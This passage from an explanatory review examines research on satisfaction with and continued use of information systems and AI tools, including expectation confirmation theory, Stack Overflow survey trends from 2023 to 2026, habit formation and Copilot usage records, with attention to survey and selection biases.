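The obvious way to avoid asking people to remember their expectations is to measure expectation before use and experience afterwards, then subtract one from the other. In the example above, this gives −1 for the first analyst and +1 for the second. Brown and colleagues explain why researchers should avoid such *difference scores* too, and recommend a polynomial equation instead:

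satisfaction = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

X is experience and Y is expectation. The squared terms let the effect of each variable grow or shrink as that variable increases. The product XY lets a good experience count for more or less among people who expected a lot than among others.

A difference score is a special case of this equation, in which b₂ is exactly the negative of b₁ and the last three terms are zero. Using one assumes that an extra point of expectation lowers satisfaction by exactly as much as an extra point of experience raises it. It also assumes that someone who expected a 7 and got a 6 is as satisfied as someone who expected a 3 and got a 2. Researchers can test both assumptions by fitting the full polynomial.

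A difference score (experience minus expectation) can also mislead because it includes experience itself. If people are satisfied simply because a system is good, the score will still correlate with satisfaction, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the gap between experience and expectation matters.

Brown and colleagues' data show how easily a difference score can mislead. They surveyed employees of 17 banks that were converting to a new owner's computer system, first after training and again four to six months after the system went live, and analysed the 648 people whose jobs had stayed the same. Satisfaction correlated 0.66 with experienced usefulness and +0.26 with expected usefulness, so people who expected more tended to be more satisfied. That is the opposite of what one would expect if high expectations led to disappointment. Yet the difference score (experience minus expectation),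 calculated from the correlations they printed, would still correlate about 0.39 with satisfaction, which looks like decent support for Oliver's theory.

### What the bank employees' answers showed

The researchers compared three versions of the theory, each of which requires a different pattern of coefficients. In the *disconfirmation* version, satisfaction rises with experience and falls equally fast with expectation. In the *ideal point* version, people are most satisfied when they get what they expected, and less satisfied when the experience is better or worse than expected. In the *experiences only* version, expectations don't affect satisfaction.

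The data clearly ruled out the first two. For ease of use, only experience had a clear effect. For usefulness, with both ratings measured from the middle of the scale (so that a 5 counts as 1), the result was:

satisfaction = 4.988 + 0.429X − 0.012Y − 0.006X² + 0.039XY + 0.004Y²

Apart from the constant, only the coefficients of X and XY were statistically significant. The equation explained 50 percent of the variance in satisfaction.

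Both analysts in the earlier example experienced a 5, so X is 1 for both. The first expected a 6, so her Y is 2, and the second expected a 4, so her Y is 0.

First analyst: 4.988 + 0.429 − 0.024 − 0.006 + 0.078 + 0.016 = 5.48

Second analyst: 4.988 + 0.429 − 0.006 = 5.41

The analyst who expected more is 0.07 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale. The ECM predicts the opposite, though the difference is too small to matter in practice. By comparison, an employee who expected a 5 would be about 0.45 points more satisfied if she experienced a 6 instead of a 5. If expectation had lowered satisfaction as strongly as experience raised it, the analyst who expected less would have been 0.86 points more satisfied.

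The averages show the same pattern. Employees had expected an average usefulness of 5.59 but experienced only 4.85. Their average satisfaction was still 5.39, well above the middle of the scale.

Brown and colleagues suggest that people adjust their judgment of a system towards what they had expected, because a mismatch between the two is uncomfortable. Someone who expected little from a good system rates it slightly lower as a result, while someone who expected a lot appreciates it more readily.

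The test favored experience over expectation. Employees rated their experience after months of use, when they had also formed feelings about the system, but they rated their expectations right after training. Ratings from the same period tend to agree more closely, for the same reasons that single surveys are unreliable. This could exaggerate the importance of experience and hide a small effect of expectation, but it is less likely to turn a strong negative effect of expectation into a slightly positive one.

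If satisfaction depends mainly on how useful people now find a system, UTAUT can capture most of what matters by measuring current beliefs, and the ECM's comparison with earlier expectations adds little. But researchers can measure those beliefs only after people have used the system. The usefulness that employees expected after training correlated only 0.22 with the usefulness they reported months later, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. Forecasts based on beliefs at adoption therefore rely on ratings that may soon be out of date.

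### Do high expectations help or harm?

If disappointment is the main danger, managers should promise little and let staff be pleasantly surprised. Research on lotteries offers some support for this, as it found that people enjoy a good outcome more when they had expected a bad one. But lottery players know exactly what they won. Employees have to judge for themselves how useful a system has been, so their expectations can influence the judgment more.

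*Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) compares six versions of expectation confirmation theory.

| Version | How people respond | Who is more satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | They move their judgment towards what they expected | The one who expected 6 |
| Contrast | They exaggerate the gap between expectation and experience | The one who expected 4 |
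| Generalised negativity | Any gap, good or bad, lowers their judgment | Neither |
| Assimilation-contrast | They play down a small gap and exaggerate a large one | The one who expected 6, if one point is a small gap |
| Experiences only | They ignore what they expected | Neither |
| Expectations only | They ignore what they experienced | The one who expected 6 |

The contrast version is closest to Oliver's original idea and to the advice to promise little. Assimilation is more plausible for complicated technology. The Newcastle University review *expectation confirmation theory* points out that people may rely on their expectations when they find it hard to evaluate a product's performance. An analyst who can't easily check whether an assistant's summaries are accurate might keep thinking well of them because she expected them to be good.

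The 2014 study surveyed 1,113 people at two points in time and used polynomial models to compare the six versions. The assimilation-contrast version best explained intention, use and satisfaction. On this account, high expectations help if the system comes close to meeting them but do harm if it falls far short, and the people who expected most are then the most disappointed.

*Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* (2012), by the same three researchers, combined this version with prospect theory, a theory of decision-making in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Their model accounts for both the size and direction of the gap, so falling two points short of expectations can do more harm than exceeding them by two points does good. This study also had 1,113 participants at two points in time, so the two papers probably share their data, and their agreement shouldn't count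 as independent confirmation.

An earlier study, *Expectation Disconfirmation and Technology Adoption* (Venkatesh and Goyal, 2010), found a different pattern in data from 1,143 employees who were getting a new technology. Over six months, intention to continue using it was lower both when the system had been worse than expected and when it had been better. That fits generalised negativity, and would make it best to set realistic expectations. One of Venkatesh and Goyal's explanations was that even a pleasant surprise can cause cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with what they believed.

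These studies disagree. Expectations played almost no role in the 2008 bank data, the 2010 data suggested that any surprise is bad, and the 2014 analysis found that the effect depends on the size of the gap. The bank study is also hard to reconcile with assimilation-contrast. Suppose experience stays at 5 while expectation rises from 1 to 7. Under assimilation-contrast, satisfaction should first fall as a big pleasant surprise becomes a small one, then rise as expectation pulls judgment upwards, and finally fall again if the shortfall becomes large. A curve with two turns needs cubed terms, because squared terms allow only one. Brown and colleagues tested cubed terms on the bank data in 2008, but they added nothing significant, although gaps of two points or more must have been common.

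Part of the disagreement may come from differences between people. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which perfectionism and sensitivity to unmet expectations changed how expectations affected satisfaction. The same gap may seem large to one employee and small to another, so a firm's average curve could describe neither of them. None of the polynomial studies gives much support to keeping expectations as low as possible. In the bank data, a one-point increase in the system's usefulness raised satisfaction far more than any change in what employees had expected of it.

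## How satisfaction with AI tools has changed over time

Most studies measure users' satisfaction with AI tools only once, so they can't show whether it has changed. Some researchers have surveyed people before and after they started using a tool, and one large survey of software developers has included questions about AI every year since 2023.

### Students who had used ChatGPT

In *A structural model of student continuance intentions in ChatGPT adoption*, Saxena and Doleck (2023) surveyed 106 students at a university in North India who had used ChatGPT. Most were studying computing, and their average age was just under 19. Saxena and Doleck used Bhattacherjee and Lin's later version of the ECM, which includes subjective norm. The model explained 60.5 percent of the variance in continuance intention. Usefulness and satisfaction both predicted intention, while subjective norm had no clear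 effect.

That is well above the 41 percent in Bhattacherjee's bank survey, so the ECM seems to work for chatbots. But disconfirmation, the extent to which ChatGPT had turned out better than expected, correlated 0.80 with continuance intention. On its own it would account for 64 percent of the variance, more than the whole model explains.

The model does worse than its own ingredient because it allows disconfirmation to affect intention only through usefulness and satisfaction. If that were right, the other correlations would imply one of about 0.68 between disconfirmation and intention, not 0.80. Adding a direct path changes the picture a lot. Disconfirmation then has a coefficient of about 0.57 on intention, compared with 0.18 for satisfaction and 0.12 for usefulness. (These figures come from the correlations that Saxena and Doleck printed.)

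Disconfirmation and usefulness correlated at 0.85, or about 0.90 after correction for unreliable scales, so the students hardly distinguished between the two. The 60.5 percent may therefore largely reflect how consistently students expressed one general opinion on one questionnaire. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that a pleasant surprise keeps students using ChatGPT whatever they now think of it.

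### Reasons to stay other than satisfaction

*Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention for generative AI* (2025) reports an online survey of 446 people in the United States. It applies the investment model, which psychologists developed to explain why people stay in relationships. In that model, people are committed to a partner if they are satisfied, have put a lot into the relationship and think their alternatives are poor.

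Satisfaction and investment both increased users' commitment to ChatGPT, and commitment increased their intention to continue using it. The expectation-confirmation model (ECM) has no variable for investment. A consultant who has spent months saving prompts and project files in one chatbot may stay with it even if she becomes less happy with its answers, because switching would mean rebuilding them in another tool.

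The quality of the alternatives had no significant effect on commitment. People who found ChatGPT friendlier and more fun also rated the alternatives more highly. They may like chatbots in general, or they may give high ratings to everything. Either tendency would make it hard to detect whether a good competitor draws users away.

Paying customers are a harder test for the ECM because they have to decide every month whether the tool is worth the fee. *Coinciding users' goals* (Ngoc and Tseng, 2025) studies ChatGPT Plus subscribers and argues that the ECM has trouble explaining why they may keep subscribing even though their satisfaction fluctuates and the tool often gives wrong answers. The paper attributes this to *goal-congruent outcomes*, which are results that help users achieve what they set out to do.

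The study assumes that subscribers' satisfaction fluctuates, so it provides no evidence of how much it varies. But a survey of office workers, *Subscription intentions for ChatGPT plus*, also found that satisfaction did not follow the pattern traditional models predict. In that survey, service quality and ChatGPT's perceived intelligence affected both satisfaction and goal-congruent outcomes.

The ECM could account for the effect of goal-congruent outcomes through perceived usefulness, which is arguably a similar concept and has its own path to continuance intention. But satisfaction would then matter less than Bhattacherjee expected.

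### Five combinations that lead to the same intention

Wolf and Maier (2024), in *ChatGPT usage in everyday life*, asked whether users differ in their reasons for continuing to use ChatGPT. About six months after its release, they screened 1,000 people in the US and found 642 who had used it. Of these, 279 completed two further questionnaires carefully enough to be included. The first covered six beliefs and motives, and the second, a week later, continuance intention.

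The one-week gap makes it less likely that a passing mood inflated the correlations. Usefulness correlated 0.56 with intention, compared with 0.71 among the Indian students, though the two samples differ in many other ways. The researchers measured each variable only once, so the study can't show change, even though they call their data "multi-wave". They also didn't measure satisfaction or confirmation.

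Wolf and Maier used *fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis*, which identifies combinations of conditions instead of giving each condition a weight. It converts every score into a degree of membership between 0 and 1, so that a 7 on ease of use counts as almost fully "easy" and a 4 as halfway. Six conditions, each high or low, give 64 possible combinations. Wolf and Maier kept those that at least three people showed and that consistently accompanied high intention, then simplified the list to five.

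| Type of user | High on | Low on | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitive | Ease, novelty, usefulness, wanting to know | – | 0.70 |
| Curious | Ease, novelty, usefulness, wanting stimulation | – | 0.79 |
| Extrinsically motivated | Ease, usefulness | Wanting to know, to accomplish and to be stimulated | 0.27 |
| Comprehensively motivated | Ease, usefulness, and all three of those motives | – | 0.62 |
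| Passionate | Ease, novelty, wanting to know, wanting stimulation | Wanting to accomplish | 0.40 |

Coverage is roughly the share of high continuance intention that a combination accounts for. The shares add up to more than 1 because many people fit more than one combination.

Usefulness appears in four of the combinations but not in the passionate one. The ECM could miss such a difference because it gives usefulness a single coefficient for everybody. But the five types are also compatible with an additive equation like the ECM's. If intention were the average of the six scores, people could reach a high average with different sets of high scores, and the method would report each set as a separate combination. No combination explained low intention, so the study doesn't help much in predicting who will leave.

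Wolf and Maier also interviewed 15 people in Germany, whose accounts fit Ngoc and Tseng's idea of goal-congruent outcomes. One of them asks ChatGPT for 20 ideas at a time: "Of those, 19 are crap, but there might be one" to build on. That is poor accuracy, but this user needed only one good idea.

### Does the appeal wear off?

A *novelty effect* occurs when people rate something highly or use it often because it is new, then lose interest as they get used to it. Wolf and Maier's results seem to predict one for ChatGPT. They found that high perceived novelty was a necessary condition for high continuance intention, meaning that people who strongly intended to keep using ChatGPT almost always found it novel. If novelty is necessary, intention should fall as ChatGPT becomes familiar.

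There is reason to doubt this, because most people found ChatGPT novel in mid-2023, so most people with high intention would have found it novel even if novelty made no difference. The problem is clearer for ease of use, the other necessary condition. Ease scores averaged 5.59 with a standard deviation of 0.97, so if they followed a bell curve, about 95 percent of users would be above the middle of the scale. Ease also had the weakest correlation with intention of all six conditions, at 0.32. The method includes a check for conditions that are necessary only because nearly everyone meets them, and ease passed it narrowly, scoring 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60.

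Novelty passed by a wider margin, at 0.69, and correlated 0.58 with intention. But Wolf and Maier also identified two groups of four people who didn't find ChatGPT especially novel and still had high intentions. All eight found it useful and easy. This is too few people to be conclusive, but it suggests that usefulness can keep intentions high once the novelty has gone.

When interviewed 15 months after ChatGPT's release, seven of the 15 participants were using it every day at work, so its appeal outlasted the first year for some people. However, the researchers recruited participants from their own circles, and all 15 had a master's degree or equivalent, so they may have been unusually likely to find uses for ChatGPT.

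To detect a novelty effect, researchers need to follow the same users over time and see whether their ratings fall. Comparing new and experienced users isn't enough. People who lose interest stop using the tool, so the experienced group would consist mostly of those who still like it.

### The same people before and after

In the pilot at Apuliasoft, the Italian software company, almost everyone hoped for faster development, and 16 of the 17 people who answered the second survey (94 percent) reported it. But at least ten of the 27 people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. If none of those ten had become faster, the share would be 16 out of 27, or 59 percent. The true share is probably between these two figures.

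In *Reveal the dynamics of mobile health services continuance intention* (2025), Ma, Li and Suo worked with a Beijing hospital that was launching an app for online consultations and health monitoring. They recruited people who had come for a routine physical examination and had never used the app, surveyed them three times, and analysed the responses of the 236 who completed all three. This design is stronger because the researchers asked about expectations at the time instead of relying on people's memories.

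They used a *latent growth model*, which gives each person a starting level and a rate of change:

intention = starting level + rate of change × time

The model then tests what predicts the rate at which a person's intention changes. For example, someone whose intention starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 from each survey to the next would be at 5 by the third. If intention tends to fall faster among people with higher expectations, then expectation predicts the rate of change, which a single survey could not show.

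Intention to continue using the app fell over time, faster among people who had expected more from it and more slowly among those whose expectations it had met. Expectations also mattered more for people without a chronic disease. Ma and colleagues had reasoned that these people need the app less and so change their minds about it more easily.

These results fit the ECM better than the bank data, in which expectations had almost no effect on later satisfaction. They also support the advice not to promise too much. But people who expected a lot may have started with higher intentions, which had more room to fall. Also, the researchers measured intention, which can drop for reasons other than dissatisfaction. Someone whose health question has been answered may be happy with the app but have no further use for it.

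Leaving out people who missed a survey probably made the decline look smaller, if those who stopped using the app were also more likely to drop out of the study. It is also hard to distinguish a steady decline from a quick early drop that levels off, the pattern expected from a novelty effect, with only three surveys.

### Developers' opinions from 2023 to 2026

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a yearly survey of people who write code. Stack Overflow (2023) reported that 77 percent of respondents were favorable towards AI tools. Use of the tools then rose sharply while opinion of them became less favorable, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The table gives the published figures.

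| Year | Use AI tools | Favorable | Unfavorable | Trust the accuracy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | – | 42% or 48% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 6% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | 22% | New question |

The two figures for trust in 2023 come from different accounts of the same survey. Stack Overflow's announcement gives 48 percent, but the answers reported in TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023) add up to 42 percent. The figure for use in 2026 comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary of the results by Ardan Labs, a software training company.

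In the published figures, use rose while opinion fell until 2025, and opinion then recovered slightly. Stack Overflow (2025) announced that year's results with the headline that trust in AI had reached an all-time low. But the kinds of people asked these questions varied from year to year.

### Who answered the questions

In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 60,907 people said whether they used AI tools. About 46,000 used them or planned to, and 45,873 people answered the question about how favorable they were toward them. About 37,600 used them, and 37,302 people answered the question about trust. These close matches suggest that the survey asked for opinions only from people who used AI tools or planned to, and asked about trust only those who used them.

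In the 2025 survey, the corresponding counts were 33,662, 33,412 and 33,244 (Stack Overflow, 2025). Nearly everyone answered all three questions, including the 16 percent who neither used AI tools nor planned to. Those people are presumably much less favorable than the rest, so including them lowers the average even if nobody has changed their mind.

If none of the 16.2 percent who neither used AI tools nor planned to were favorable, the favorable share among the other 83.8 percent was 59.7 ÷ 0.838 = 71.2 percent. This is an upper limit, and the same calculation gives one for the other groups.

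| Measure | 2024 | 2025, published | 2025, upper limit for the group asked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable, all respondents | 71.9% | 59.7% | 71.2% |
| Favorable, professional developers | 72.0% | 61.2% | 71.7% |
| Favorable, people learning to code | 72.2% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| Trust the output, all respondents | 43.0% | 32.7% | 41.7% |

The 12-point fall in favorable opinion could therefore be almost entirely due to the change in who answered. If one in ten of those with no plans to use AI were favorable, the figure for people who use AI or plan to would be about 69 percent, a fall of three points. If one in ten non-users trusted the output, trust would be about 39 percent, so it probably fell somewhat among users, but by much less than the headline figure.

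People learning to code are an exception. Even at the upper limit, their favorable share fell by nearly seven points. Stack Overflow thinks the novelty is wearing off as students run into inaccurate and confusing answers, and these figures give some support to that explanation. But many of the 2024 learners were probably no longer learners by 2025, and the number answering the question about use fell from 6,781 to 2,843. The 2025 learners may have been less keen on AI from the start.

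Researchers could replace these limits with exact figures. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers without identifying information. Researchers could therefore select the AI users in each year and compare their opinions, but they couldn't tell whether any of the same people responded in both years.

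### New users can lower the average

Comparing only users from year to year could still be misleading, because the group of users keeps growing. Suppose 60 out of 100 developers use AI in one year and 45 of them like it, which is 75 percent. The next year, another 20 start using it because their employers expect them to, and only 8 of these like it. Now 53 of the 80 users like it, so the approval rate has fallen to 66 percent even though no developer has changed their mind.

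This could explain part of the fall from 77 to 72 percent between 2023 and 2024, but probably not all of it. The share of respondents who used AI or planned to rose from 70 to 76 percent. If both years' opinion figures refer to that group, then in each year about 54 in every 100 respondents used or planned to use AI and viewed it favorably. Newcomers alone could account for the fall only if fewer than one in ten of them were favorable, which is hard to believe of people who had just decided to use AI. Either some existing users had become less favorable, or the survey reached a different set of developers.

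Stack Overflow suggested at the time that disappointing results might be responsible, which is the ECM's explanation. Testing that explanation would require knowing what those developers had expected.

### The recovery in 2026

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 62 percent of respondents viewed AI favorably, up two percentage points from the year before, and links the rise to increased use. Among daily users, the share was 71 percent. But developers who dislike AI are less likely to use it every day, so daily users would be more favorable even if using AI had no effect on anyone's opinion.

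It is also unclear how many non-users answered the opinion question this time. About 17 percent of respondents used no AI tools. On the trust question, which had nearly as many answers, only 0.5 percent chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" and 12 percent said they didn't trust AI for most work tasks. Even if everyone in both groups was a non-user, non-users would make up less than 13 percent of those who answered the trust question, so some seem not to have answered it.

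If the 62 percent describes mainly users, it should be compared with the figure for users in 2025. About 72 percent of users were favorable that year if half of the people planning to use AI were favorable, along with one in 20 of those with no such plans. Depending on who answered, favorable opinion in 2026 either rose by two points or fell by as many as ten.

The wording of the second most positive answer also changed, from "Favorable" in 2025 to "Somewhat favorable" in 2026. People who are simply favorable now have to choose between "somewhat" and "very", which may be why "Very favorable" rose from 23 to 32 percent.

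The new trust question makes comparison even harder. Stack Overflow says that more than 87 percent of respondents have some trust in AI's output, which it calls a huge increase, but that total includes the 48 percent who trust the output when they can easily verify it. A developer who chose "Somewhat distrust" in 2025 could give that answer in 2026 without having changed her view. Only 7 percent trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions.

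Finally, the survey may be losing some of the people who rely on AI most. Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data points out, and respondents choose whether to take part. In 2026, 64 percent of respondents said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who now take all their questions to a chatbot are less likely to see the survey. If they are the most satisfied with AI, the survey understates satisfaction. Responses fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to 30,903 in 2026, a drop large enough to include many such developers.

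### Which studies can detect a change of mind

Users who leave can distort average satisfaction as much as users who join. For example, 100 users of an office assistant might report an average satisfaction of 5.0 in a first survey. The 30 least satisfied, who average 4.0, then stop using it. The other 70 average 5.4 in the first survey and 5.2 in the second. If the second survey covers only current users, average satisfaction will appear to rise from 5.0 to 5.2, even though the users who stayed became less satisfied.

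To avoid this, researchers have to ask the same people about their satisfaction at least twice, match each person's answers, and keep surveying those who stop using the tool. None of the studies of AI tools described so far is known to have done all three. The Copilot pilot at the US transportation department came closest, but it tracked moves between types of user rather than satisfaction.

Ma and colleagues' design would work for an office AI assistant with two changes. Researchers would still recruit staff before the launch, as the hospital study did. But they would ask about satisfaction as well as intention in every survey after first use, and they would also send the later surveys to people who had stopped using the assistant.

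## How use becomes habit, deepens or stops

UTAUT and the ECM both treat intention as the main route to continued use. That assumption suits new users, who have to decide whether to try a tool and what to try it on, but someone who has opened it two hundred times may now do so without deciding to.

### How repetition makes use automatic

A habit is a learned response that a familiar situation sets off automatically. Suppose an analyst receives a sales file every Monday and asks an AI assistant to summarise it. At first she considers whether that is worth the trouble. If the summaries are good enough and her Monday routine stays much the same, the file's arrival becomes a cue, and after some months she pastes the file into the assistant before thinking of any other way to do the job. Her intention then predicts her behavior less well, because she may keep using the assistant for a while even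 if her enthusiasm fades.

Ajzen, who developed the theory of planned behavior, argued that intention is still the main cause of habitual acts. In his view, the analyst is carrying out a decision she made months ago and has had no reason to revisit. The two accounts predict different behavior only when something changes. If she comes to doubt the summaries, for example, Ajzen would expect her use to fall along with her intention, while a strong habit would keep it up for longer.

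Limayem, Hirt and Cheung tested the role of habit in *How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intentions* (2007). According to the University of Arkansas' *Habit Plays Major Role in Continued Use of Information Technology, Study Finds*, they surveyed business students in Hong Kong about their web use. In week 10 the students rated their habits, satisfaction and intentions, and in weeks 11 and 13 they reported how much they had used the web. Of the 553 students who answered the first questionnaire, 227 completed all three. The stronger a student's habit, the less intention predicted later use. Habits were also stronger among students who were more satisfied and who used the web more often and for more things. Satisfaction may therefore support continued use by helping a habit to form, an effect the ECM doesn't include.

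### What a negative interaction means

An interaction term expresses this pattern:

use = b₁ × intention + b₂ × habit + b₃ × intention × habit

Collecting the terms that contain intention gives its effect on use:

effect of intention = b₁ + b₃ × habit

If b₃ is negative, intention has less effect on people with stronger habits.

*The Role of Habit in Information Systems Continuance* (Cheung and Limayem, 2005), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, followed 495 first-year students who were new to Blackboard, an optional website for course materials. The students had two hours of training and then answered surveys every four weeks. Intention had a coefficient of 0.37 on use in the first four weeks, 0.27 in the next four and 0.12 in the last four. The interaction between intention and habit had a coefficient of −0.14 in the second period and −0.32 in the third.

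Measuring habit in standard deviations from the average gives roughly these effects of intention:

| | Weak habit (−1) | Average habit (0) | Strong habit (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 6 to 10 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Weeks 10 to 14 | 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.20 |

As the theory predicts, intention mattered about as much at the end of the term as at the start for students with weak habits. The estimate of −0.20 for students with strong habits is less plausible, since it would mean that they used Blackboard less if they intended to use it more. It probably reflects imprecision, because the published test statistics imply that the true interaction in the last period could be anywhere from about −0.63 to almost zero.

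The growth of the interaction from −0.14 to −0.32 is uncertain for the same reason. The change is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. Intention's coefficient fell by more, from 0.37 to 0.12, but these two figures aren't directly comparable. The first equation contained only intention, while the later ones also contained the students' earlier use, which accounts for some of what intention predicted alone.

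The measure of use could also create a negative interaction between habit and intention by itself. Students rated their use on scales that ended at "always" and "once a day". A student with a strong habit may already be at the top of both scales, so a stronger intention could not raise their score.

### When habit and intention work together

*Use IT again?* (2022) found the opposite pattern at a European university that had introduced a new system for registering for exams and managing courses while keeping the old ones available. Students answered four surveys, three weeks apart, and 335 of the 1,062 who had registered for the study remained at the end. The effect of intention on use grew over time, while the effect of habit showed no clear change. The interaction between the two was close to zero at first and then became positive, so intention came to predict use more strongly among students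 with stronger habits.

The paper's explanation is that students had a choice of systems and opened one only when they had something to do. To use the new system, a student needs both the intention to register, which an exam deadline gives her, and the habit of using that system instead of the old one. Browsing the web, by contrast, requires no particular task, and the students in Hong Kong had no obvious substitute for it.

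Most AI assistants seem closer to the European case. An employee usually opens a chatbot because she has a task, and she could instead use a rival chatbot or a search engine, or do the task unaided. If the comparison holds, habit may determine which tool she turns to, while intention continues to affect whether she uses one at all. This prediction rests on data from one university system, though, and the students who kept answering the surveys may have been unusually engaged with that system.

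### Is habit more than past use?

The habit scale in UTAUT2, like any habit scale, may mostly measure past use. Thompson and colleagues left habit out of their 1991 model of computer use for this reason. They argued that habit, defined as how often someone does something, was the same thing as the use they wanted to explain.

Later scales measure automaticity instead of frequency. Cheung and Limayem's scale includes the statement "Using Blackboard has become automatic to me", which a frequent user could disagree with. The developers at Apuliasoft, for example, used generative AI often but had middling habit scores. Other statements are less specific to habit, since a student who has carefully compared the options could also agree that Blackboard is "an obvious choice" for a task.

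Cheung and Limayem showed statistically that their students distinguished habit from intention, but the objection concerns the difference between habit and past use. *Online consumer retention* (2007) came closer to addressing it in a survey of 122 online shoppers, which treated shopping habit and shopping experience as separate concepts. The two had similar effects on the intention to buy again, so it remains unclear whether measuring both is worthwhile.

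Changing the setting would test for habit better than measuring past use does. If the button for an AI assistant in office software moves to another menu, people who used the assistant out of habit should use it less for a while, even if they like it as much as before. People who decide each time whether to use it should look for the button and carry on. Two employees with the same record of past use could then behave differently, and past use alone couldn't explain the difference.

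Past use can also change what people believe. Kim and Malhotra (2005), in *A longitudinal model of continued IS use*, combined TAM with three processes that take place over time. People update their old opinion of a system instead of forming a new one from scratch. They infer what they think from what they do, an idea psychologists call self-perception. And they repeat what they did before. The first two come down to something like this:

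usefulness now = a₁ × usefulness before + a₂ × use in between

If a₂ is positive, using a system raises a person's opinion of it. An employee who notices that she has opened the assistant every day this month may conclude that she must find it useful. UTAUT has no path from use to belief, so a researcher applying it would conclude that her belief caused her use.

### Which features people use

Hours of use can't show whether someone is doing more with a tool. Jasperson, Carter and Zmud argued in 2005 that organisations were wasting much of what they had spent on software, because most employees relied on a few features and rarely looked for further uses. The researchers proposed studying how people use individual features instead of whole systems. An employee with an AI assistant in her spreadsheet program might at first use it only to fix formulas, then later try its charts and summaries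 or find a purpose nobody had suggested, such as checking suppliers' invoices against their contracts. If she also gets faster, her hours of use may fall even as she does more with the assistant.

Use deepens when people learn and apply more of a technology's functions after adopting it, which Hsieh, Rai and Xu (2011) call *extended use* in *Extracting Business Value from IT*. Habit can limit extended use. For example, someone who pastes the sales file into an AI assistant every Monday without thinking isn't considering what else the assistant could do.

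*A Mechanism-Based Process Model of Postadoption Usage Dynamics* analyzed 18 months of records showing which mobile banking features customers used. It distinguished five paths, labeled minimalist, decliner, centrist, maximizer and expander. In its account, customers begin by evaluating the app, settle into habits and then change their behavior when they have new needs. For example, a customer who only ever checked her balance may start using transfers when her daughter goes to university, even if her opinion of the app hasn't changed.

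Researchers using UTAUT could ask about beliefs and intentions for each feature. This would probably improve the predictions, since an intention to "use the system" doesn't specify what a person will do with it. But researchers would have to list the features in advance, which is hard for a chat assistant because people can use it for almost anything they can put into words.

Researchers sort conversations with general chatbots by purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers consumer use from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Work-related messages grew steadily, but non-work messages grew faster, rising from 53 percent of all messages to more than 70 percent. Performance expectancy concerns work, so it has little to do with most of this use.

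### What usage records show about AI tools

Total message volume is also a poor guide to individual use, because it rises whenever new people sign up. Chatterji and colleagues therefore grouped users by when they joined. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, notes that activity among established users levelled off in the last quarter of the data. Grouping users this way still doesn't settle whether individuals are doing more, because if an average covers only people who are still active, it will rise when light users leave.

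*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that avoids that problem. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave half of 7,137 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Employees were free to ignore the tool, and the researchers followed everyone with a licence for about six months, whether or not they used it.

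In the first weeks, 55 percent of those with access used Copilot in a given week. The share then fell to about 37 percent and stayed there for the last two months. That resembles a novelty effect, although some firms held training sessions at the start, which would also have raised early use.

The steady 37 percent was made up of different employees from week to week. Only 1.6 percent of employees with access used Copilot every week, and about 10 percent never used it. The median employee used it in 39 percent of weeks. Because most people moved in and out of use, a researcher who treated one inactive week as stopping would wrongly count many of them as having stopped.

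Use also varied widely between firms. The average employee with access used Copilot in 6.3 percent of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75 percent at the firm with the highest. Employer alone explained 26 percent of the variance in how regularly people used it. Their earlier activity in email, meetings and documents explained 12 percent, and their industry less than 5 percent.

A supporter of UTAUT could attribute the differences between firms to facilitating conditions and social influence, since firms differ in training and in how managers talk about AI. Dillon and colleagues suspect something similar but had no data on either factor. They also had no survey answers, so they can't show whether employees' beliefs differed between firms before Copilot arrived or whether the firms' own practices produced the differences. Their records do suggest that the many acceptance studies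 that sample employees from a single company miss a large source of variation.

The records also show that Copilot was most popular in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, followed by Outlook and Word. At firms where few people used Copilot, users were more likely to use it for email and less likely to use it for meetings. Dillon and colleagues think the meeting tools may be more valuable when coworkers use them together. If so, a person could come to use Copilot more because her coworkers do, even if her own view of it stays the same.

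### Do people get better with experience?

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, compared newer and longer-standing users in its March Economic Index report. The report used a sample of a million conversations from the company's chat service and developer interface, collected between 5 and 12 February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier used Claude more for work and for a slightly wider range of tasks. They were also more likely than newer users to refine an answer over several turns, and less likely to hand over the whole task.

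Their conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, in Claude's own assessment. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as financial modelling. It was about four points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, country and type of use.

Anthropic interprets this as possible evidence of learning by doing, but acknowledges that the data exclude people who left within six months. In an invented example, 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 80 percent of their conversations, half succeed in 60 percent, and nobody improves. After six months, 45 of the more successful people remain but only 15 of the others, so the average success rate per person rises from 70 to 75 percent.

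| | More successful users | Less successful users | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| After six months | 45 | 15 | 75% |

The average has risen by five points even though no one has learned anything. Comparing people within the same task doesn't remove this bias, because people who do badly at financial modelling with Claude are also the most likely to stop using it for that task.

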